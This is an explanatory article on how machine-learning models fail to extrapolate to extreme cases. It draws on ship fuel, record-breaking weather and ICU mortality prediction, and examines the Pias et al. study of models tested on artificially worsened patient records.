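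The differences were largest when the training data came from one type of ship, dry bulk carriers or container ships, and the test data came from the other. Container ships are faster and have different hulls and engines, so nearly every feature was outside the training range. Models that only rescaled the engineering calculation, using two fitted numbers, predicted fuel use to within a few percent. The tree models predicted far too much fuel for dry bulk carriers and far too little for container ships.

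The last test changed only the ships' speeds. Kasahara and colleagues recalculated each ship's features as if it had sailed up to 20% slower or 10% faster over the same distance. By the cube rule, the power a ship needs is roughly proportional to the cube of its speed, but a slower ship takes longer to arrive, so its main engine's fuel use for the trip is roughly proportional to the square of its speed. Sailing 10% slower should therefore save about 19% of that fuel. The machine learning models predicted almost no change, and some predicted that faster ships would use less fuel. Structural regressions with unrestricted coefficients also predicted too small a change.

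This error could reverse a policy decision. In an illustrative cost-benefit calculation for dry bulk carriers, models with the engineering response implied that slowing down saves more in fuel and carbon than the longer voyages cost, while models with a flat response implied the opposite.

To test whether extrapolation explained the flat response, the team replaced the reported fuel use with the result of the engineering calculation and retrained the machine learning models. These data contained no measurement error, and the correct answer was known at every speed. The tree models, especially the gradient boosting model, still deviated from that answer near the ends of the speed range, but too little to explain their flat response to the real data.

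Changing the speeds did not move most ships far from the training data. The team measured each ship's distance from the original records, accounting for correlations between features, and set a threshold that 5% of the original records exceeded. For the machine learning models' features, only 10% of records exceeded the threshold when speeds were reduced by 20%, and still only 5% did when speeds were raised by 10%.

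To test measurement error, they simulated ships whose drag and engine efficiency differed from the assumed values by about 15%. The models' response to speed stayed correct, but it weakened in some models when the errors were linked to speed, as they would be if operators chose their speed according to the ship's true efficiency. At a realistic strength of that link, all the models except one type of linear regression stayed close to the engineering response. They also examined the nonlinearity of the structural regressions, which include squares and cubes of engine load. None of the three explanations fully accounts for the weak responses.

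Nobody observed the same ships at the altered speeds, so the engineering response is only a benchmark. It may be too steep, since Kasahara and colleagues cite a study of tankers in which fuel use rose less than the cube rule implies at the speeds the ships usually sailed. Still, the experiment suggests that when a hospital's risk model barely responds to a worsening measurement, extrapolation may not be the cause, and more records of extreme patients may not fix it.

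### Record-breaking weather

Weather forecasting offers an unusually clear test of extrapolation because the extremes happen and instruments measure them. Zhang and colleagues compared HRES, a European model that calculates the weather from physical equations, with three neural networks trained on past weather (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi). For each place on a global grid and each calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed from 1979 to 2017. They counted any later value beyond these as a record, so every test case had at least one variable outside its past range for that place and month. In 2020 alone, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records on land outside Antarctica.

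The networks mostly had smaller errors than HRES over all the weather of 2020, but on record-breaking weather HRES had smaller errors than all three networks at almost every forecast length, from hours to days ahead. The networks predicted temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records, and they predicted too few records. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record, as if each forecast had a soft cap near the most extreme value in training, while HRES's errors grew much less.

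Another possible reason the forecasts are too mild is that developers often train weather networks to minimise squared error. A network trained this way tends to predict an average of the possibilities when the outcome is uncertain. This averaging should matter most for forecasts many days ahead, but HRES had its largest advantage in the shortest forecasts, so averaging is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

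Zhang and colleagues selected the records by their outcomes, which could have favoured a model that predicts extremes too often. They therefore ran a second test on cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still did better, and it also did better in 2018, when the Pacific was in a different climate phase. The 2018 test matters particularly for GraphCast because the version that produced the 2020 forecasts was trained on data up to 2019 and may have learned from some values beyond the 1979–2017 records.

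The counts overstate the number of independent cases, since one heatwave can break records at hundreds of neighbouring grid points. A local record may also be ordinary weather elsewhere. If the training data contain no 40 °C days for one town, they still contain such days for many others, and a network could in principle apply what it learned from those. GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because similar storms had occurred in other regions.

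Much of this does not carry over to patients. HRES can forecast a record temperature because the equations for air and heat still hold at temperatures a place has never had. Doctors have no equally accurate equations for the risk of death in septic shock. Logistic regression also has a fixed formula, but its developers chose it largely for convenience, so the success of HRES is not evidence that logistic regression extrapolates well. Weather services also measure the temperature whatever the forecast was, whereas doctors treat patients they believe to be in danger, which changes the outcomes.

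### Which models extrapolate best

Models with a correct formula did best in these tests. PySR succeeded when it found the rule behind a table, and HRES succeeded when the weather went beyond its past range. But a simple formula is no advantage in itself. Linear regression failed on most of the mathematics tables, and the fixed engineering response failed on the slowest and fastest dry bulk carriers.

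Tree models are clearly weak when the correct answer is above every training outcome, as in the mathematics tables. This can't happen with a risk of death, because the training outcomes are already 0 and 1. The results on the largest ships are a closer parallel, because the features were out of range and the trees' predictions were too low. Yet both tree models did better than the network on the real ships in *Wild-Tab*, at least when the developer chose the network's settings in the usual way. A flat prediction may therefore do less harm than a trend that continues in the wrong direction.

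The results differ most for neural networks. TabPFN v2.5 followed the trend beyond the range of the training answers, RealMLP did about as badly as the trees, and the weather networks behaved as if their predictions were capped. The straight-line theorem for simple ReLU networks does not predict such a cap. The weather networks have far more inputs and a different structure, so they may be closer to the image networks whose predictions drifted towards a constant. A hospital therefore cannot tell how a particular model will extrapolate just from knowing that it is a neural network.

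Accuracy on ordinary test data also did not reliably predict how well a model would extrapolate. TabPFN v2.5 was the best tabular method on both splits of the school problems, but on the weather records and the real ships in *Wild-Tab*, the models with the smallest errors on ordinary test data extrapolated worse than their rivals. A hospital choosing between two risk models would need to compare them on held-out patients with extreme values, even if one model is clearly better on a random test set.

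## Why the records of very sick patients mislead a model

Testing a model on held-out patients with extreme values can show how well it continues a trend, but the trend in the records may be wrong. A regression extends its last slope beyond the training range, and a tree keeps predicting its last value. In medical data, that slope or value is often wrong even within the range, because very sick patients are rare and hospitals treat them more intensively than others. Analysts may also leave these patients out of the data set or alter their most extreme values.

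### Few extreme cases

Hospital laboratories keep lists of critical values, results so abnormal that the patient may die unless somebody acts at once. Wongkrajang, Leelanuwatkul and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of laboratory critical value reporting on patient management*, found that 2,722 of 253,537 results (1.1%) at Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok were critical in January 2018. They consider this rate high and suggest that it reflects the many complex cases other hospitals refer to Siriraj. Arbiol-Roca, Corral-Comesaña and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of laboratory critical values at a referral Spanish tertiary university hospital*, found rates of 0.9% for urgent tests and 0.08% for routine ones. *Critical insights*, a study of one laboratory's blood counts and clotting tests, reports 2.4%. Hospitals choose their own tests and cut-offs, so these rates are only roughly comparable.

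There are far fewer extreme results for a single measurement in one direction. At Siriraj, 45 of 31,896 sodium results (0.14%) were above 160 mmol/L. At that rate, 7,000 records would include about 10 such results, from even fewer patients if some had repeat tests.

Such a small number of cases has little effect on training, which minimises the average *loss*, a penalty for wrong predictions. For risk models, the loss is usually −log of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. If one patient in 1,000 in the lactate example had a lactate of 8 mmol/L, eliminating the straight line's error for these patients would reduce the average loss by only 0.0008, from about 0.15. A patient far from the average affects the fit of a straight line more than a typical patient does, but the line also has to fit the other 999.

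Developers could add a separate term β to the log-odds of patients with very high lactate. Regularisation, a penalty on large effects, would then shrink this term, as it shrinks the values of small leaves in boosting. A common version adds λβ²/2 to the total loss, and the best β satisfies

observed deaths − predicted deaths = λβ

If the records include 10 such patients and 9 of them died, a model without the penalty would predict a 90% risk of death for them. With λ = 1, β is 1.76 and the model predicts 72%. With 1,000 such patients and 900 deaths, the same penalty would leave the prediction at almost 90%.

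Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, show what a model can learn from sparse extremes in real data. They used the records of 14,199 patients with pneumonia, of whom about 11% died, to fit a *generalised additive model*. Such a model learns a separate curve f for each feature and adds the curves up:

log-odds of death = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

A doctor can plot each curve and see what the model has learned. The curve for age rose quickly from 66, levelled off at a high risk in the late eighties and dropped above 100. Few patients were 95 or older, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that the drop was not real. They could not tell whether patients' risk stopped rising in the late eighties or the model had failed to learn a further rise.

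Deaths are rare too. Shimada, Nakabayashi and Komatsu (2023) worked with 223,422 sets of tests from a Tokyo hospital in *Short-term All-cause In-hospital Mortality Prediction by Machine Learning Using Numeric Laboratory Results*. Only 0.6% of the sets came from the last seven days of a patient's life. They trained their model on 934 sets from those last days and 934 others. This gives deaths more weight, but it adds no patients with values the hospital had never recorded. It also raises the share of deaths in the training data to 50%, so the model's raw probabilities of death will be much too high unless somebody corrects them.

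### Outcomes under treatment

A laboratory phones a critical value through to the ward so that staff can act on it. At Siriraj, staff responded to 29.8% of the critical potassium results they were told about with treatment, further tests or both within 30 minutes. The outcome in the records is what happened after such care. If staff treat a share *t* of the patients with a given value, then

recorded risk = t × (risk with treatment) + (1 − t) × (risk without treatment)

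Suppose the risk without treatment is 20%, 40% and 60% at three increasing levels of a blood value, and treatment cuts it by two thirds. If staff treat 10% of patients at the lowest level, half at the middle one and all at the highest, the recorded risks are 19%, 27% and 20%. A flexible regression curve fitted to these records would slope downward at the top of the range and predict an even lower risk for a sicker patient.

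The best-known case comes from a mid-1990s project that trained models to decide which patients with pneumonia needed a hospital bed. As Caruana and colleagues recount, one system learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where they did so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that followed the rule might have sent patients with asthma home, without the care that had lowered their risk.

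Neural networks were the project's most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still chose logistic regression for use on patients. Both kinds of model had learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma, but developers could see and change the asthma coefficient in the regression, whereas nobody could check which other such patterns the networks had learned. The additive model of Caruana and colleagues learned the same asthma pattern and also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care.

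In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in blood values. They fitted additive models to three versions of MIMIC, the intensive care records from Boston, which together span three decades. Risk was low for sodium between 135 and 145 mEq/L (the same as mmol/L) and rose above that, as doctors would expect. But in all three versions, risk started to fall at 150, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than those at 145. In the most recent version, staff also gave more water and electrolytes to patients with sodium of about 150 or higher.

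Creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, showed a similar pattern. In the most recent records, risk was highest between 3 and 5 mg/dL and fell sharply above that. Use of continuous renal replacement therapy, a slow form of dialysis, jumped at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that any accurate model trained on these records has learned that severely raised sodium is less dangerous than moderately raised sodium. Extending that downward slope beyond the training range would make the error larger.

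The evidence that treatment causes these dips is indirect, because it shows only that the curves change where treatment rates change. Lengerich and colleagues say that proof would need prospective studies, and that sparse data can also produce apparent jumps. For creatinine, another plausible explanation is that people on long-term dialysis lower the average risk at the top of the range, since they can have very high values without being acutely ill.

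Whether the learned curve counts as an error depends on how the model is used. In his slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the pneumonia model good for health insurers, who need to know what happens to patients under usual care. He says it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment, because their decisions change the care that keeps patients' risk low.

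### Danger at both ends

For many measurements, both high and low values are dangerous, so a risk curve can change direction for reasons unrelated to treatment. In the pneumonia model, the risk was low for body temperatures between 36 and 40 °C, somewhat higher between 32 and 36 °C and much higher above 40.5 °C. A straight line can't fit both branches, though a flexible curve can if the records include enough patients on each side. If the log-odds rise by 0.4 for each degree above or below 37 °C and patients are spread evenly on both sides, the best-fitting line is flat, and temperature has no effect on the model's predictions. If nearly all the patients have a fever, the line slopes upwards, and the model predicts a lower risk for hypothermia than for a normal temperature, as in the earlier example of the man at 30 °C.

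Whether a model learns the risk of low or high glucose can depend on which department supplied the records. Among inpatients at Siriraj, 56 critical glucose results were below 40 mg/dL and 5 were above 400. Among outpatients, 14 were below 40 and 84 were above 400. A model fitted to the inpatient records could therefore learn that risk falls as glucose rises. In the outpatient clinic, it would then give its lowest risks to patients with dangerously high glucose.

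When a risk curve changes direction, Lengerich and colleagues use its shape to judge whether the cause is biology or treatment. If both low and high values of a measurement are harmful, the curve usually has a valley, with the lowest risk at the healthy value, while treatment tends to produce a peak at an intermediate value. In their pneumonia data, the creatinine curve had a valley at about 1 mg/dL and a peak at about 3.5 mg/dL. Their automatic search for treatment effects looks only for peaks.

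### Patients who never enter the cohort

Before training, researchers decide which patients to include, and a common rule leaves out those who die soonest. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017) built a widely used set of prediction tasks from MIMIC-III in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data*. One task is to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours in intensive care, so they dropped every stay shorter than that. This and a few other exclusions reduced 42,276 stays to 21,139. They do not report how many of the excluded patients died. Ulmer and colleagues tested uncertainty methods on a MIMIC-III cohort of the same size, and *Multi-Modal Contrastive Learning for Online Clinical Time-Series Applications* (2024) still uses the task.

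Excluding stays shorter than 48 hours removes patients who recover quickly as well as those who die quickly, so it distorts the risk curve at both ends. In a hypothetical group of 100 very sick patients, 80 die, 50 of them within 48 hours, and all the survivors stay longer. The cohort includes 50 of these patients, of whom 30 die, so their recorded risk is 60% instead of 80%. In a hypothetical group of 100 moderately ill patients, 10 die, 2 of them within 48 hours, and 48 others recover and leave within that time. The cohort includes the remaining 50, of whom 8 die, so their recorded risk is 16% instead of 10%. The gap between the two groups' log-odds of death shrinks from 3.6 to 2.1.

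These figures are correct only for patients who have already spent two days in intensive care. If a hospital uses such a model at admission, the figures will be wrong, because new arrivals include patients who will die within those two days.

Harutyunyan and colleagues also left out every admission with more than one intensive care stay or a transfer between units. This removed patients who deteriorated after leaving intensive care and had to return.

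In another task, the model predicts every hour, from the fourth hour onwards, whether the patient will die within the next 24 hours. This avoids most of the problem because it includes most early deaths. But each hour counts as a separate case, so a patient who dies after 12 hours contributes about 8 cases, while one who stays for 10 days contributes more than 230.

### Values that change before training

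Patients in the cohort rarely have every measurement, so analysts have to fill the gaps. The older pneumonia records stored a value as 0 if nobody had measured it or staff had assumed it was normal. As a result, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, and nobody had one between 40 and 120 beats per minute. A doctor who entered a healthy patient's true heart rate of 70 would get a prediction for a range in which the model had no data.

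The model also predicted a lower risk for patients without a test for blood urea nitrogen, another marker of kidney function. Caruana and colleagues think this is because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. But if a patient is so ill that staff have had no time to take blood, her record has the same gap, and the model would lower her predicted risk too.

Harutyunyan and colleagues fill a gap with the patient's previous value or, if there is none, with a preset normal value. For their neural networks, they add a marker that distinguishes real measurements from filled-in ones. A network can then respond to a missing test, but the marker doesn't record why the test is missing. Other papers, including *On the Importance of Step-wise Embeddings for Heterogeneous Clinical Time-Series* (2023), use the average of the training data when a patient has no earlier value.

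Analysts also delete extreme values, because some of them are typing errors or faulty readings. A common method, the box-plot rule, takes the range that holds the middle half of the values, extends it on each side by 1.5 times its width, and treats anything beyond that as an outlier. In the lactate example, the limit would be 5.75 mmol/L, so the rule would discard a true lactate of 8. If the software then filled the gap, the record would show an earlier value of perhaps 3, or a normal value of 1. Shimada and colleagues apply the rule more carefully, excluding outliers when they calculate the mean and standard deviation of each test but still scoring the extreme results.

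A milder method is to clip values, which means setting any value beyond a limit to that limit. If developers clip lactate at 5, even a regression or a ReLU network becomes flat above 5, because it receives the same input for lactates of 5, 8 and 20. *On the Importance of Step-wise Embeddings for Heterogeneous Clinical Time-Series* reports that clipping reduced performance on early prediction tasks, so its experiments used unclipped values. The extremes evidently contained useful information as well as errors.

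### Several failing organs

Most risk models add up log-odds, so each additional problem multiplies the odds of death. Suppose a patient with no failing organs has a risk of 2%, and each failing organ multiplies the odds by 4. The predicted risk is then 7.5% with one failing organ, 25% with two and 57% with three. But failing organs can make each other worse. Failing lungs deprive a weak heart of oxygen, for instance, and a weak heart sends less blood to the kidneys. If each pair of failing organs also doubled the odds, the true risk with three would be 91%.

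A model can represent this only if it includes interactions, which are effects of particular combinations of features. With 46 features there are 1,035 possible pairs and 15,180 possible triples. Caruana and colleagues ranked the pairs by how well they explained the simpler model's errors, then used cross-validation to choose how many to keep. They kept 10 pairs and used no triples. This kind of selection will usually leave out an interaction that matters only for a handful of very sick patients, because including it barely improves the average fit. Trees and neural networks can learn interactions without anyone listing them, but they need cases to learn from.

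A model can also overestimate the risk. If high lactate and failing kidneys both result from the same fall in blood pressure, adding their separate effects counts part of the danger twice. A regression fitted to both features corrects for this overlap only as far as it occurs in the training data.

A combination of test results can signal danger even when no single value is extreme. In Shimada and colleagues' validation data, 589 sets of tests came from the last week of a patient's life, and the hospital's list of critical values missed 282 of them. Their boosted tree model, which combined the results, missed 129 and raised fewer false alarms. Part of its advantage may come from the patient's department and location, such as intensive care, which the model also used.

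### One patient, step by step

In this invented example, a hospital has fitted an additive model to records of intensive care stays of at least 48 hours, and uses it in the emergency department to decide who needs an intensive care bed. A woman arrives in septic shock with a lactate of 8 mmol/L, a temperature of 35 °C and a creatinine of 6 mg/dL. Her blood pH is 7.10, which is dangerously acidic, but nobody has measured it yet.

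With ordinary ward care, her true log-odds of death are 2.4, a risk of 92%. This is the sum of a baseline of −4.0, 2.4 for lactate, 1.2 for pH, 0.8 for temperature, 1.0 for creatinine and 1.0 for the combination. The table starts from this total and introduces the errors one at a time.

| Stage | Source of error | Change in log-odds | Risk after this step | Would more records of the same kind help? |
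|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The software clips her lactate to 5 | −1.2 | 77% | No |
| Preparation | It fills in a normal pH of 7.40 | −1.2 | 50% | No |
| Model | The baseline is too high because the cohort omits quick recoveries | +0.4 | 60% | No |
| Model | The lactate slope is too shallow, because of few cases and missing early deaths | −0.3 | 52% | Partly |
| Model | The temperature trend comes from patients with fever | −1.6 | 18% | Only with enough cold patients and a curve that can bend |
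| Model | The creatinine curve dips where dialysis starts | −0.7 | 10% | No |
| Model | There is no term for the combination | −1.0 | 3.9% | Only with enough such patients and a suitable term |

The screen shows a risk of 3.9%, so a rule that refers only low-confidence predictions to a doctor would not refer her.

The sizes of these errors are arbitrary, and few real models would have all of them at once. The creatinine error would also be smaller, or absent, if she were certain to receive dialysis. Still, six of the seven steps lower her predicted risk. A larger data set would make the creatinine dip look more trustworthy by narrowing its confidence interval. The developers would need to know who received dialysis, and why, to correct the dip. They could correct the clipped lactate with only the original value, which the laboratory probably still has.

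An hour later, her lactate has risen to 12 and her temperature has dropped to 34 °C. Her true risk is now 99%, but her predicted risk falls to 2.7% because the clipped lactate is still 5 and the model treats the lower temperature as an improvement.

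## Mortality models tested on artificially worsened patients

The additive model in the example above lowered a woman's predicted risk as she got sicker. Researchers can look for such errors by worsening a value in a patient's record and checking whether the predicted risk rises. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, mainly with models that predict death in hospital from data on the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay.

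### Five healthy patients and 177,507 test cases

The team trained its models on the MIMIC-III cohort that Harutyunyan and colleagues had assembled, where mortality was 13.2%, and separately on 30,681 stays from eICU, where it was 11.5%. Most tests compared a logistic regression, an LSTM and a channel-wise LSTM, which processes each measurement separately before combining them. After recalibrating each model, the team chose a risk threshold above which a prediction counted as an alert. The threshold was 22% in the tests with one altered vital sign.

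Pias and colleagues started with five MIMIC-III patients who had survived and whose vital signs were steady and healthy. For some test cases, they replaced one vital sign with 48 new hourly values that varied around a chosen level, and kept the rest of the record. The levels ran from the lowest to the highest value in the data, in steps of one unit. For others, they moved two or six vital signs at once into *critical zones*, ranges that doctors consider dangerous. The six signs were systolic and diastolic blood pressure (the highest and lowest pressure during a heartbeat), blood glucose, heart rate, breathing rate and body temperature.

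Of the 177,507 cases, 126,950 have several altered vital signs, 42,500 have two, 7,075 have one and 970 have altered coma scores. In the last 12, a patient gradually deteriorates. The team labelled a case as a death if its values stayed in a critical zone, so a model was correct on such a case only if its predicted risk exceeded the threshold. Two doctors reviewed 18 cases, and the team derived the labels for the other 177,489 from published ranges for healthy people.

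### Missed cases

| Model | Correct with one altered vital sign | Correct with several |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% |
| LSTM | 37.8% | 45.7% |
| Channel-wise LSTM | 22.4% | 69.3% |

The channel-wise LSTM was the worst model when one sign changed and the best when several did. Pias and colleagues suggest that several abnormal signs give a model more information, but the additional signs did not help the logistic regression.

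The abstract gives the share of missed "injuries" as 66%. The main text does not explain how the researchers calculated this, although the six percentages in the table average 36.5%, which would mean that the models missed 63.5%. According to Virginia Tech's press release *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations*, current models would miss 66% of critical injuries in hospitals. The figure also appeared in Axios' *AI failed to detect critical health conditions* (2025). But it comes from testing models that the researchers trained themselves on artificial cases, so it does not measure how often a hospital's own software misses real patients.

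When only one measurement was altered, the channel-wise LSTM predicted an average risk of only 5% for patients with very fast breathing and between 1% and 8% for those with a temperature below 34 °C. The ordinary LSTM responded more strongly to both. It was the only one of the three models whose predicted risk rose for both high and low systolic pressure, but it missed slow breathing, high temperatures, abnormal glucose and low blood oxygen. The logistic regression responded at only one end of each range.

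To see where the LSTM lost this information, the team recorded the outputs of its internal units. These changed sharply as temperature fell from 36 to 34 °C, but most barely changed with glucose or diastolic pressure. Lowering the threshold would therefore have helped little with these two measurements, because the network's output was nearly the same for healthy and dangerous values.

The logistic regression lowered its predicted risk for every case with six critically high vital signs. Thirteen of its 17 measurements have negative coefficients, meaning that higher values lower the predicted risk. As an invented example, suppose fast breathing, a fast heart rate and high glucose add 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1 to the log-odds of death, while a high temperature and two high blood pressure readings subtract 1.2, 0.9 and 0.4. The net effect is −0.8, so a patient's predicted risk would fall from 2% to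 0.9% after all six signs became dangerously high.

The channel-wise LSTM made a different kind of error on the coma scores, sometimes predicting a lower risk of death for a worse injury. On the Glasgow Coma Scale, doctors rate a patient's eye opening from 1 to 4, speech from 1 to 5 and movement from 1 to 6. A total of 8 or less means a severe injury, and 9 to 12 a moderate one. For a patient with perfect scores for eyes and speech, the LSTM predicted a risk of 1% with a movement score of 1, but 58% with a movement score of 3, which is a milder injury. It also gave 15 severe cases a risk close to zero and some severe injuries a lower risk than moderate ones, while the logistic regression gave every severe injury a risk of at least 30%.

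Pias and colleagues conclude that simpler models may suit such scores better. However, they gave the models the scores in different forms, which may explain part of the difference. The logistic regression received each score as a number, so its prediction had to rise or fall steadily with the score. The networks received a separate yes-or-no input for each possible score, and had to learn from the data that a 2 lies between a 1 and a 3. Some of the score combinations are also very unlikely in practice. In one that the LSTM got wrong, the patient speaks normally but neither opens their eyes nor moves.

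For the 12 cases of gradual deterioration, the team used *gradient ascent*. They began with a healthy survivor's record and repeatedly changed the values in the direction that increased the LSTM's loss fastest:

new values = old values + step size × slope of the loss

For a survivor, the loss grows with the predicted risk of death, so each step moves the patient towards values for which the LSTM predicts a higher risk. In nine cases one vital sign worsened, and the LSTM raised an alert for five, the channel-wise LSTM for four and the logistic regression for two. In the other three cases, blood oxygen, temperature and diastolic pressure all fell. The LSTM detected all three cases, the logistic regression two and the channel-wise LSTM none.

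The doctors had confirmed that all 12 patients were at high risk, so these labels are more trustworthy than most of the others. But the comparison favours the LSTM, because its own slopes determined how the patients deteriorated. Even so, the average risks it predicted for the cases it detected were only 22% to 23%, barely enough for an alert.

### Trees and transformers

The predictions of two boosted tree models, XGBoost and AdaBoost, hardly changed when vital signs did. A random forest responded well to changes in most vital signs, in both MIMIC-III and eICU, but not to very fast breathing. Pias and colleagues later describe all three models as unresponsive, which does not fit their own result for the forest. Any tree model's prediction stops changing once a vital sign passes the model's last threshold for it, so this limit cannot alone explain why the boosted models did so much worse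 than the forest.

The team also trained a transformer, a network that relates all hours of the record to one another at once. It responded more than the LSTM, especially to fast breathing, high systolic pressure and low temperature. It still missed slow breathing and high temperatures, and its predictions on the eICU version of the test fluctuated widely.

### Oversampling and reweighting

Deaths are a small minority in these records, and developers often try to correct such an imbalance before training. Pias and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with the LSTM. One of them, SMOTE, creates artificial deaths. It takes a patient who died and a similar patient who also died, with features x₁ and x₂, and places a new case at a random point between them:

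x_new = x₁ + u·(x₂ − x₁), where u is between 0 and 1

ADASYN uses the same formula but creates more cases near patients who died and are surrounded by survivors in the data. Reweighting increases the penalty for errors on patients who died, without adding cases.

None of the three methods solved the problem. With SMOTE, the LSTM still gave low risks to patients with critically high breathing rates, temperatures or systolic pressures. With ADASYN, it responded better to high systolic pressure but did poorly in the other tests. Reweighting slightly improved the response to low systolic pressure in the eICU version but made it worse in the MIMIC-III version. The results were similarly mixed for networks that predict cancer survival.

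SMOTE adds little because every new value lies between two existing ones. If nobody who died had a breathing rate above 45, no artificial patient will either. Reweighting instead balances the two outcomes in MIMIC-III by counting each death about 6.6 times as much as each survivor. In a flexible model, this multiplies every patient's predicted odds of death by about 6.6, so the ranking of patients stays the same, and a new threshold cancels most of the increase.

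Pias and colleagues argue that changing the training data is not a feasible solution, because there are too many possible kinds of very sick patient to cover. This claim goes further than their experiment supports, because all three methods they tested balance the numbers of deaths and survivors, and none deliberately adds patients with extreme vital signs. In its press release, Virginia Tech suggests using carefully designed synthetic cases to make training data more diverse.

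### When a missing alert is correct

The study's cancer tests show how much its results depend on the labels. The team trained networks on SEER, a US cancer registry, to predict whether a patient would survive for five years. The breast cancer network was trained on 248,751 patients and raised an alert if the predicted chance of survival was below 71%. It raised no alerts when the team changed only tumour size, even above 50 mm. It raised alerts in 74.4% of cases when many lymph nodes contained cancer, and in at least 90% when tumour size, lymph nodes and grade (a rating of how fast the cancer grows and spreads) were all at their worst.

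When the team changed only the tumour grade in survivors' records, setting it to 4, the worst rating, the network raised an alert in 6.7% of cases. The team counted the rest as failures because it had labelled these patients as unlikely to survive. But 2,362 of the 3,002 patients in the data with grade 4 tumours survived, or 79%. A network that predicted a 79% chance of survival for such patients would be right on average but would fail this test, because 79% is above the threshold.

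The same problem may affect the vital-sign cases, since nobody knows the true risk of an artificial patient. The team made an alert harder to reach by starting with very healthy patients. If a model gives a starting patient a risk of 2%, one altered sign has to multiply the odds of death by 14 to reach the threshold of 22%. For a patient with the average risk of 13.2%, it would only have to multiply them by 1.9.

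Data from hospital wards also suggest that one extreme sign seldom means imminent death. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients* cites more than 8 million observations with the National Early Warning Score (NEWS). Only 0.06% of patients with a total below 5 died within 24 hours, compared with 1.78% of those with 5 or more. NEWS gives at most 3 points for each vital sign, so a patient with a single extreme sign would be in the lower group. These figures do not apply directly to the artificial patients, because many patients in the lower group had no extreme sign, the artificial patients had abnormal values for two days, and the models predicted death at any time before discharge. Still, "death" is probably too strong a label for many of the single-sign cases.

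A fairer test is whether the predicted risk moves in the right direction. When all six signs became critically high, the channel-wise LSTM raised its predicted risk in over 90% of cases and the LSTM in about two thirds, while the logistic regression never did. We can tell that the regression was wrong without knowing the patients' true risk, as long as we assume that six dangerous values are worse than none.

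### How unusual the test patients are

The altered levels lay between the lowest and highest values in the data. For a network that receives hourly values, the study therefore mostly tests performance under thin support and hidden extrapolation. It provides less evidence about patients with a value outside that range.

The logistic regression and the tree models are a partial exception, because they received summaries of the 48 hours, such as the mean and the minimum. Suppose one patient in the records briefly breathed 60 times a minute. That rate is within the training range for a single hour, but an artificial patient who breathes at that rate for two days may have a 48-hour mean far above anyone else's. Some of the cases were probably outside the training range of these models, even though every hourly value was within the range in the records.

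Pias and colleagues measured how far the test cases had shifted from the training data using the Wasserstein distance, the average amount a feature's values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance from the MIMIC-III training data was 33.4 for the cases with several altered signs and 12.4 for the ordinary test set. In the breast cancer data, it was 9.8 for cases with three altered features and 2.1 for the ordinary test set. The team suggests that the smaller shift partly explains why the breast cancer network did better. But the distance depends on the units of the features, so comparing 33.4 with 9.8 means little. Relative to the ordinary test sets, the breast cancer cases had shifted further: their distance was 4.7 times that of the ordinary test set, compared with 2.7 times for MIMIC-III.

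A test patient can be impossible even when every value is within the observed range. The team raised diastolic pressure through its whole range while leaving systolic pressure at a healthy level. Near the top of that range, diastolic pressure would exceed systolic pressure, which is impossible by definition. In the cancer tests, tumour sizes went up to 986 mm because the registry contains that value, but a breast tumour almost a metre across is surely a recording error.

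The number of cases also makes the evidence look broader than it is. Apart from the 12 gradual deteriorations, which started from three other survivors, every case with altered vital signs came from one of the same five patients. Thousands of variations on one patient's record can show in detail how a model responds to that patient, but not whether it would respond the same way to someone who already has failing kidneys. Such patients are more common in intensive care than people with healthy vital signs.

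Pias and colleagues expected the models to do worse on cases that differ from the training data, but they consider the failures unacceptable because such conditions could occur in real patients. This argument is good for the gradual deteriorations, which the doctors reviewed, and for many of the cases with several abnormal signs. It is much weaker for cases where the diastolic pressure is higher than the systolic pressure.

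### Related tests on other models

The closest later studies change patients' records in similar ways but test other models. In *DeVisE*, Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025) used the admission notes of 1,001 intensive care patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston records. They changed one vital sign or demographic detail at a time to produce 166,731 altered cases, then asked eight language models to predict death and length of stay. They checked whether the predicted risk moved in the expected direction and rose steadily with severity, rather than labelling patients as deaths. The models differed substantially in how consistently and proportionately they responded, and ordinary accuracy scores did not show these differences. This supports testing responses separately from accuracy, but the language models had not been trained on these records for the task, so the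 study does not replicate the failures of the LSTM or the logistic regression.

Some models trained on patient records do predict higher mortality when a patient's test results are worse. *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026) describes a network with 146 million parameters that simulates what happens to a patient next. Simulated mortality rose with higher creatinine in a test on 183 patients, and with higher C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, in a test on 184. These results count against Pias and colleagues' broad conclusion that models trained only on patient data are grossly inadequate, but they cover only two blood tests.

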